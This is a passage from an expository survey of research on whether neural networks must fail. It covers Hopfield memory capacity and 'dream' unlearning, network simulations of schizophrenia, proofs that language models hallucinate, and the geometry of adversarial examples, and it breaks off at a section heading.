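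A network can also avoid overload without more neurons. Hopfield limited each weight to whole numbers between −3 and 3, so a weight at the maximum could not increase further. New patterns then gradually overwrote old ones, and the network could still retrieve recent memories with slightly more noise. Large trained networks also lose old abilities when they learn new ones, but they store information differently and need separate experiments.

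### Dreaming as a repair mechanism

In *The function of dream sleep*, the biologists Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison (1983) applied this kind of theory to the brain. They argued that an overloaded network might make bizarre associations ("fantasy"), fall into the same few states whatever the input ("obsession"), or respond to signals that should have no effect ("hallucination"). Genes cannot specify every synapse in the cortex, so growth and experience must set many of them in a partly random way. Crick and Mitchison concluded that unwanted patterns of activity, which they called parasitic modes, "will be unavoidably generated".

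They suggested that a brain could avoid the resulting failures by shutting off its inputs and outputs, stimulating itself at random to set off the parasitic modes, and weakening the synapses responsible. This process resembles REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams, so on this account people dream in order to forget.

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer had independently tried the same remedy on a computer. They started a network in a random state, let it settle, and then applied the storage rule in reverse, at about a hundredth of its normal strength. Random starts tend to end in the deepest and widest valleys, so repeating the procedure makes those valleys shallower. In a network of 32 units with five memories, the easiest memory to reach was at first three times as accessible as the hardest. Unlearning reduced that ratio to 1.4 and made false memories less accessible, but too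 much of it destroyed the real memories.

Later versions store far more. *Eigenvector Dreaming* (2023) reports that unlearning allows error-free recall up to about 0.59 patterns per neuron if it stops in time. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) adds a step that reinforces real memories, which raises the limit to about 1, the maximum for a network of this type with equal weights in both directions.

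| Storage method | Patterns per neuron | 1,000 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0.138 | 138 | 1,380 |
| With unlearning | 0.59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| With unlearning and reinforcement | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The simulations show that unlearning would be useful, but not that sleeping brains do it. Crick and Mitchison pointed out that newborn babies may have eight hours of REM sleep a day, at a time when their brains are forming many new connections, and that animals deprived of REM sleep usually make up for it later. Both facts fit their theory, but they would also fit a theory that REM sleep strengthens useful memories. A commentary in the science magazine Discover adds that the theory is very hard to test and that nobody knew how dreams could cause unlearning, or whether brains can unlearn at all.

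Experiments on mice have since supported both views. In 2016 Boyce and colleagues found that disrupting a brain rhythm during REM sleep made memory worse. In 2019 Izawa and colleagues found that silencing a group of neurons active in REM sleep improved later memory, which suggests that those neurons normally promote forgetting. Forgetting and strengthening may both occur in REM sleep, but neither experiment tested whether sleep specifically removes false memories.

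### Simulated psychosis

Other researchers have deliberately damaged networks to see whether the output resembles a mental illness. The frontal cortex loses 30 to 40% of its synapses during adolescence, and schizophrenia, which can cause hallucinations and delusions, often begins soon afterwards. In *Synaptic Elimination, Neurodevelopment, and the Mechanism of Hallucinated “Voices” in Schizophrenia* (1997), the psychiatrists Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan therefore asked what happens when a network loses too many connections.

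Hoffman and McGlashan's network had 148 units and a vocabulary of 30 words. It turned artificial sound patterns into words, using a working memory of the preceding words to help fill in unclear ones. After training it on 256 sentences, they removed the weakest connections in its working memory. The share of unclear words it detected rose from 67% to 91% when they removed up to 64% of the connections. When they removed between 80 and 95%, however, the network began to produce a word during pauses, when it had no input.

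The hallucinated word was always "won't", and it appeared only after nouns that it had followed in training. The hallucination was therefore an exaggerated form of a normal expectation. Removing units instead of connections never caused hallucinations, whether Hoffman and McGlashan removed the most active units, the least active or a random selection.

This result runs counter to the claim that dense connections cause failure, because the false percepts appeared only after most of the connections were gone. *Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia*, a later article, describes a similar effect in a Hopfield-like memory network. Removing weak connections over longer distances fragmented the network and created local parasitic states, which mostly intruded when the input was ambiguous.

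Evidence from patients supports part of the model. If voices come from a faulty working memory for speech, people who hear them should have particular difficulty following unclear speech. *Selective Speech Perception Alterations in Schizophrenic Patients Reporting Hallucinated “Voices”* (1999) tested this on 24 patients who heard voices, 21 patients who did not and 26 healthy people, and reported selective problems in the patients who heard voices. But many faults could impair speech perception, so this does not show that these patients had lost too many synapses. The voices patients hear also usually speak in phrases or sentences, often with no speech before them, whereas the network produced one word.

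A later study, *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia* (Hoffman, Grasemann and colleagues, 2011), used DISCERN, a neural network that learns and retells stories, to compare eight simulated faults that might underlie schizophrenia. The network first learned 28 simple stories, half of them first-person accounts of everyday life and half about crime, according to Discover's *Does. Not. Compute*. One of the faults was a loss of connections, as Grasemann, Miikkulainen and colleagues report in *Evaluating computational models of language disturbance in schizophrenia*.

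For comparison, lecture slides also called *Neural network models of schizophrenia* describe a study in which 37 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 20 healthy people heard three stories and retold them a week later. The patients recalled 41% of the material on average, compared with 67% for the healthy group. Their average score for derailment, or drifting from one story into another, was 0.122, compared with 0.011 for the healthy group.

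"Hyperlearning", in which the network overreacts to its prediction errors while storing a memory, best reproduced the patients' mistakes. The network then put characters into the wrong stories. For example, it might confuse the narrator of a first-person story with a gangster, which resembles a delusion about oneself. The result surprised the team, which had expected excessive pruning to fit best, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia*.

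The match makes hyperlearning a more plausible explanation than the other seven faults, at least for errors in retelling stories. It cannot rule out explanations beyond these eight or show that the patients' brains had this fault. All eight faults matched the healthy group equally well, so a good match alone is weak evidence. The study also does not bear directly on scale, because hyperlearning changed how strongly the network learned, not how many units it had.

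### Memories with much larger capacity

The limit of 0.138 applies to Hopfield's storage rule, not to dense networks in general. A dense associative memory weights each memory by the square of its overlap, or by an even steeper function. With 1,000 units, a correct memory has an overlap of 1,000 and a wrong one typically has about 32. The correct memory therefore has about 30 times the influence of a wrong one under Hopfield's rule, but about 1,000 times if the network squares the overlaps. With squaring, the network can store tens of thousands of random patterns instead of 138.

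However, ordinary synapses connect only two neurons and cannot do this calculation directly. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) describes a standard solution, which is to add one hidden neuron for each memory. In one example, the network stores 25 patterns per visible neuron, or slightly less than one pattern per neuron when the hidden neurons are included.

*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, 2026) avoids this problem by letting each hidden neuron represent a component that many memories share. With enough visible neurons, every combination of active hidden neurons can be a stable memory, so ten hidden neurons could give 1,024 memories and twenty more than a million. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* reports that even ordinary Hopfield networks can learn to store exponentially many patterns after training on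 only a tiny fraction of them.

These networks can store so much because their memories share a common structure. A network that has seen only a few examples must have stable states that nobody stored. A state that fits the structure of the real patterns is a useful generalisation, and one that doesn't is a false memory. Removing all unstored states would therefore also remove the network's ability to generalise.

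### Damage and spare units

Large networks can also lose units without failing. Hopfield found that errors in his networks increased only slowly as more synapses failed. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved an exact limit for networks that pass signals forwards without loops. Suppose that the output may be wrong by at most ε, that the intact network is wrong by at most ε′, and that w is the largest weight from any unit to the output. A network with one layer then still works after losing any f units if

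f ≤ (ε − ε′)/w.

If the permitted error is 0.10, the intact network's error is 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any six units. If a larger network achieves the same accuracy with weights half the size, it can lose any twelve. A network with the minimum number of units for its task cannot lose any and still perform it.

A network with more spare units may need more training data. Spare units also offer less protection against units that send wrong signals than against units that stop sending signals. If signal strength is unlimited, a single unit sending wrong signals can ruin the output of a network of any size. In networks with several layers, an error may also grow as it passes through each layer, so adding layers can undo the benefit of adding units.

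Living networks can also recover after they fail. For *Vitality of Neural Networks under Reoccurring Catastrophic Failures*, Sardi, Goldental and colleagues (2016) grew cultures of about 1.3 million rat neurons and blocked most of their inhibition. Bursts of activity exhausted the neurons, and the whole network repeatedly fell silent, sometimes for tens of seconds, but it always restarted without help. A new burst could begin once the average neuron's chance of responding to a signal exceeded 1/K, where K is the average number of connections per neuron, so more connections make a restart easier. Sardi and colleagues expect the length of the silences not to depend on the network's size.

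### Which claims survive

The existence claim, one of the four claims about unavoidable failure, holds for any memory of fixed size that must store arbitrary patterns. A network of 1,000 units has about 500,000 connections. If each weight takes 16 bits, the weights hold about 8 million bits, enough for about 8,000 unrelated patterns of 1,000 bits each. No storage rule can exceed this limit, but a network that stores fewer patterns need never reach it.

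These models do not support a general floor claim, because recall errors in a Hopfield network become extremely rare as the load falls. At 0.05 patterns per neuron, interference initially outweighs the input favoring the correct state in only about one unit in 250,000. The models do not support the growth claim either, since adding neurons or connections makes overload less likely unless the number of patterns also rises. The trade-off claim has the most support. A network can avoid overload by forgetting old memories or keeping spare units, and it can reduce false memories by unlearning, but too much unlearning destroys real ones.

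## Proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods

Hallucinations in language models are a counterpart to the false memories of a Hopfield network, and many appear nowhere in the training text. Since 2023, several research groups have published proofs, based on very different assumptions, that hallucinations are unavoidable. Some assume only that a language model is a computer program, while others assume that its probabilities match the text it learned from, or that it has limited memory. Proofs that assume less generally provide less information about how often hallucinations occur.

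### A wrong answer for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make the fewest assumptions in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input, and the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to each input. They say a model hallucinates if, however long it has trained, its output differs from f on at least one input.

The proof starts with a list of models and a list of questions. Suppose there are three of each, and every answer is yes or no.

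| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses each answer in bold. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the bold answers lie on the table's diagonal.

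The construction also works for infinite lists, with a separate row for every stage of each model's training. A larger model, or one with more training, is another row, so the truth still differs from its answers somewhere. If the questions allow many possible answers, the truth for question 10 can differ from the answers of all of the first ten models. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, since model 10, for example, is wrong about question 10 and every question after it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that output probabilities, by making each model's most probable answer wrong on one input.

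A weakness of the proof is that it chooses the truth after fixing the models, much as a quizmaster could make every contestant fail by choosing the correct answers after hearing theirs. It supports only the claim that there is some possible truth about which the models would err, and leaves open whether any model must err on the questions people actually ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents the result as holding "no matter how large or how well-trained" a model becomes, but acknowledges that the argument needs a truth defined from outside the set of models.

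Xu and colleagues also name real tasks that current models cannot compute, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only A and B. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or about a million when n is 20, and the running time of current models grows too slowly with n for them to print the full list. However, a model that replied that the list was too long would also fail under the formal definition, even though it stated nothing false.

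Refusing some questions gives a model only limited protection against stating falsehoods, because the diagonal argument applies again once the model answers a question outside its training data. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to models that use external databases, which provide information about the truth itself.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that there is a single set of correct answers that every possible language model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute these answers, since that program would itself be a language model that never erred. But they also prove that training can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given a suitable training method,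 enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

Both results can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of the questions a model receives are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. If the model answers every question of up to 20 words correctly and every longer question wrongly, it fails on infinitely many possible questions but only about one in a million of those it receives.

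The weakness of this reply is the amount of data it may require. The theorem assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so in the worst case a model must see nearly every question people are likely to ask. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Suzuki and colleagues therefore show that the diagonal argument cannot support a floor claim, but they do not show that a realistic amount of data would make hallucinations negligible.

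### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how many hallucinations the gaps in real training data should cause. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

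The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated if it generates certain pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing from the data. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them were the only sighting of their species. About 5% of future sightings should then be of new species. Likewise, if 20% of the facts in a training set appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in fresh text should be missing from the training set.

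A calibrated model therefore leaves roughly 20% of its probability for statements it has not seen. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In its simplest form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of arbitrary facts, H is the number of possible hallucinations and n is the number of training documents. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over training sets. The last two terms are usually tiny, so the bound depends mainly on M and miscalibration.

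This result sets a floor on the hallucination rate, but only for calibrated models and arbitrary facts. The floor doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model has the same one. More data lowers it only if the share of facts that appear exactly once falls, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions this share stays constant as the dataset grows. They also warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since post-training can reduce hallucination, though it makes the model less calibrated.

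Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated as the share rose, so a rate of only 50% does not contradict the bound.

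Miao and Kearns then deliberately made language models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the examples during further training. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings they tried.

### Recognising a valid answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Both versions argue that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that cannot recognise them must also make errors when it writes.

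The proof uses an imaginary test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error;
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly (iiv stands for "is it valid");
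- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid;
- |E| is the number of plausible statements that are errors;
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and the total probability of those statements in real text.

Suppose people write equally often about each of 1,000 people's birthdays, but the training data lacks 200 of these birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so |E| is 364,000. Each also has two valid statements, the correct date and "I don't know", so |V| is 2,000 and |V|/|E| is about 0.005.

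For the 800 birthdays in its training data, the model puts all its probability on the correct date. For the other 200, it can only spread its probability over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies all 200 correct dates as errors. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole, so err_iiv is 0.1. The statements that the model counts as valid have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in real text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives

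err ≥ 0.2 − 0.005 − 0 = 0.195.

The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because one in 365 of its guesses is correct.

Nobody can count the missing birthdays in practice, but Turing's method estimates them from the birthdays that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. A correction for chance lowers this bound to about 18% for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound could not be much higher, because some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the share of facts that appear once. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training data repeats them many times.

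Calibration is a realistic assumption for base models. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down or up would reduce its training error. Training therefore tends to make δ small.

Other errors come from a model's design, and a better model can avoid them. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it gets at least half of the completions ("her mind" and "his mind") wrong. A model that uses the whole sentence can get both right. Kalai and colleagues also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counted letters reliably.

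### "I don't know" and the incentive to guess

The model in the birthday example could avoid all its errors by replying "I don't know" about the 200 missing birthdays. It would then give a total probability of 1 to the statements it counts as valid, but these would make up only 0.8 of real text, so δ would rise to 0.2. The theorem would still hold, because the lower bound would fall below zero and no longer require any errors.

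Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". They describe a simple system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, which disproves the claim that every language system must, but it would be much less useful than a modern language model.

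Post-training could in principle teach models to abstain in the same way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

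They also tested four leading models of the time on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table compares this consistency check with a single ordinary answer under two scoring methods.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Score if errors cost a point, one answer | Score if errors cost a point, with check |
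|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a high accuracy ranking would have a reason not to use it. It raised every model's score when a point was deducted for each error. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their penalties in the question. For example, if a wrong answer loses three points, a model gains from answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

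However, the models remained overconfident even when told the penalty for errors. When the question stated that an error would lose three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a remedy that works, but not that scoring caused the overconfidence.

The evidence on abstention fits a trade-off in which models hallucinate less by answering fewer questions but also withhold some correct answers. Adding parameters or data doesn't completely remove this trade-off, because no model could find some answers, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

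### The price of saying something new

Giving up calibration does not prevent hallucination by itself. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) found that the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework is "innovation", the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If the training data contains only true statements, every hallucination must be a statement outside that data. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, because nearly all unseen statements are false and it cannot distinguish the true ones.

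Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates must sometimes hallucinate, with a lower bound that depends on how much it innovates. More training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in such a model, and neither can changing the number of parameters. Kalai and Vempala's result had left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate it, because under their basic assumptions their bound weakens as the training set grows.

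The result covers fewer cases than the word "innovation" suggests. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is wrong for anything a model can work out, such as a sum that was not in its training data. The framework also counts any statement as a hallucination if the source of the training data could not have produced it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks.

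A model that only repeated its training data would avoid the problem, but it would lose breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid statements. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a system that sees only valid examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its errors. As Das and Srivastava explain, the two researchers proved that the system can eventually produce new examples that are all valid, even though it may be unable to identify the language.

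It is hard to do this without becoming too cautious. Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rule might be "powers of two" or "even numbers". A cautious system can continue with 32 and 64, which are valid under both rules, but it will never produce 6 or 10, even if the rule is "even numbers". A system that produces 6 will be wrong if the rule is "powers of two", and further valid examples will never reveal the error, because they don't show which numbers are invalid.

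Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas developed this trade-off in 2025. According to Kalai and colleagues, the two studies together show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid statements or fail to cover some valid ones. This claim does not depend on the model's size. More valid examples do not remove the trade-off, and abstaining reduces breadth, but feedback on errors might help, and post-training provides some.

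### Limited memory

The proofs about calibration and innovation concern facts that a model has never seen. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) modeled limited memory and showed that it can cause hallucinations even if a language model has seen every fact, its data contains no errors and it may abstain.

One proof treats a language model as a device that stores a set of random facts, such as phone numbers, and later checks whether a statement is among them. When facts are rare among plausible statements, a device that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That minimum is about 6.6 bits if the device accepts 1% of false statements and about 20 bits if it accepts one in a million. Halving the error rate adds one bit per fact. If there were a trillion plausible falsehoods, a device that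 accepted one in a million would accept a million of them.

The device could also save memory by forgetting some facts. By the same theorem, a device with 6.6 bits per fact can reduce its false acceptances from 1% to about 0.4% if it rejects 10% of the true facts. But when Guo and Li scored the device by the kind of error measure used to train language models, the best use of limited memory was to give high confidence to every fact, the same high confidence to some falsehoods, and none to the other falsehoods. A model like this cannot use its own confidence to decide when to abstain, because it is as confident in its hallucinations as in the facts it knows.

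Guo and Li found the same tendency in small networks they trained on random strings, and in existing language models they trained further on invented identification numbers and real book numbers. Their theorem supports a floor claim and a trade-off claim for a fixed amount of memory. It counts against the growth claim, since a model with more memory for the same facts can make fewer errors. However, a larger model may not use its extra parameters to store random facts, because grammar, reasoning and other knowledge also take up space. Looking facts up in an external database avoids the limit.

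### An auction of ideas

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, places the problem in how a model combines its knowledge. The argument treats the model's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- the components report their knowledge truthfully;
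- the answer has no more confidence than the components supply;
- every relevant component contributes;
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the components can achieve all four when the components compete over a fact they share. The proof uses a theorem from economics that a truthful and efficient system for combining private information cannot also balance its internal accounts. A second version of the argument covers components that output probabilities, and a third covers a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

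Suppose someone asks a model how trade talks ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could invent an agreement, refuse to answer, or describe the talks and say that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz identifies a drawback to each reply, but the only drawback to the last is that the user may find it unsatisfying. Most people would probably consider it a good answer.

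Karpowicz is careful about the limits of this trade-off claim. It does not apply to every model or question. It establishes excess confidence rather than falsehood, and an answer can have excess confidence and still be correct. The amount of excess also depends on how the analyst divides the model into components and does the accounting. In the transformer version, the excess is positive for every division, so it alone cannot explain why some answers are false and others true.

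When the theorem's conditions hold, neither more training nor more parameters can remove the conflict. A model that refuses to answer only gives up a different property, because it leaves relevant knowledge unused. External evidence can partly help, since a separate check can sometimes establish whether the evidence supports an answer, but the check cannot establish whether the evidence is true.

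## Proofs that small input changes can always cause errors

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Like a language model, it can be wrong about things that were missing from its training data, but it can also recognise a photograph and fail on an almost identical copy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. People often cannot see the change. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that a network labels "ox" until small changes to the pixels make it answer "traffic light".

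Two research groups demonstrated adversarial examples in 2013. Engineers then proposed many defences, and new attacks soon broke most of them. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, gives only partial protection. These failures led researchers to ask whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples.

### Why almost every point is close to an error

An image described by d numbers corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space, and a small change to the image moves the point a short distance. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a simple case in which every input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

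Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of the inner sphere. The average distance from other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single round cap, like the area around the North Pole. On Earth, a cap covering 1% of the surface ends at a latitude of 78.5°, thousands of kilometres from most of the surface.

In high dimensions, the same cap stretches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and when d is large, it roughly follows a bell curve centered on zero. The cap contains the 1% of points with the highest first coordinate, those above 2.33/√d. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 2.33/√d from the nearest error.

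| Dimensions of the space | Latitude where the 1% cap ends | Distance from the equator to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.5° | 1.37 |
| 500 | 6.0° | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.6° | 0.010 |

Two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.4 apart. In 50,000 dimensions, the nearest error is more than a hundred times closer than a typical point. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require cutting the classifier's error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

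The scale that matters here is the dimension of the input, not the size of the network. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on 500-dimensional spheres, including an eight-layer design with 29 million parameters. In all three designs, the distance from inputs to the nearest error was about the maximum the theory allows for the network's error rate. Large networks were no more vulnerable than small ones with the same error rate.

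Errors can also be close to random inputs when they are too rare to measure. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 500-dimensional data. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. When they trained the same design in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although some may have existed.

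A similar result holds for inputs made of yes-or-no answers. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a proof that an adversary who can change on the order of √d of an input's d answers can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For an input of 10,000 answers, that is roughly a hundred changes.

These bounds apply only to classifiers that make some errors, and a perfect classifier for the two spheres only has to measure the distance from the centre. One of Gilmer and colleagues' designs learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is nearly perfect on this task after a modest amount of training. The failure is therefore avoidable in this case, even in high dimensions.

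### Classifiers that make no ordinary errors

Shafahi and colleagues proved a stronger result that covers even perfect classifiers. They treat an image as a point in a d-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel or colour, from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to a given category. Then the share of that category's images that it either gets wrong already, or would get wrong after a change of length ε or less, is at least

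1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

Here U measures clustering as the highest density of the category's images anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the images are spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and a change of length 2 is enough for all but about three images in a million. In a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, such a change could alter each of the 3 million numbers by only about 0.1% of its range.

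A classifier that can answer "I don't know" may escape this bound because it can decline to label most of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could then push ordinary images into the "don't know" region, so the classifier would avoid wrong labels but give fewer useful answers.

### Natural images are not spread out

The formula guarantees very little if U is large, as it is for natural images, because they cluster tightly. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas a random point in the cube looks like static. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, therefore describes the version of this argument for spheres as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust recognition of real images is impossible.

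Shafahi and colleagues also proved that a higher dimension does not by itself make a task harder. Replacing every pixel in pictures of handwritten digits with a block of identical pixels can multiply the dimension many times, but the average change per pixel needed to defeat every possible classifier stays the same. Classifiers with ordinary training were still easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the training. Small colour photographs were much more vulnerable than enlarged digits of about the same dimension, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways.

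Better training could also make networks that classify digits considerably more robust without making them more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digit images but was on average 6.59 units away from digit images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 units away.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how tightly real images cluster by drawing a box around each category in three collections of pictures. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, a typical box filled only about e^(−80,000) of the available space. This estimate is rough, because calculating it required many altered copies of each picture, but such a small fraction makes U so large that the formula gives no guarantee. Tight clusters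 do not ensure that a robust classifier exists, because the categories must also be far enough apart, which the researchers could not test for natural images.

They then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at different resolutions. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the smallest changes that would fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. The typical change to a pixel therefore shrank by a factor of roughly two to five. Higher dimensions made these networks easier to fool, even though the assumptions of the proofs did not hold. The experiment does not show whether the geometry of the images or the design of the networks was responsible.

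### Are people vulnerable too?

A bound that holds for every possible classifier must also hold for people, and *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) applies such bounds to human vision. If natural images made errors from small changes unavoidable, people should make them too, but they easily recognise most of the altered photographs that networks misclassify.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the difference is in which images networks accept as members of a category. They studied small photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one category, such as cats, varied in only about 10 to 20 independent ways. The images that a standard network confidently placed in the same category varied in about 3,060 ways, and most of them looked like static to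 a person. A category this large fills so much of the space of possible images that almost any picture is close to it.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had narrower categories. Even in the most robust, the images in a category varied in about 250 ways, far more than real photographs do. This correlation doesn't prove that narrower categories would make a network robust, but it suggests that the vulnerability depends on how a network divides up the space and not only on the number of dimensions.

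Image changes designed to fool artificial networks can also affect people's judgments. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs with such changes for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong one of two categories. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered to make networks classify it as a cat slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

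Sinapayen describes a program that uses an artificial network to create new visual illusions that deceive people.

These effects are much weaker in people than in networks. A tiny change can make a network confidently mislabel a picture, but in the 2023 experiment such changes only slightly shifted people's choices between two nearly identical pictures. The experiments may understate human vulnerability, because the researchers tailored the changes to artificial networks and nobody can yet calculate the most effective change for a particular person's brain.

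### Why robustness may require a larger network

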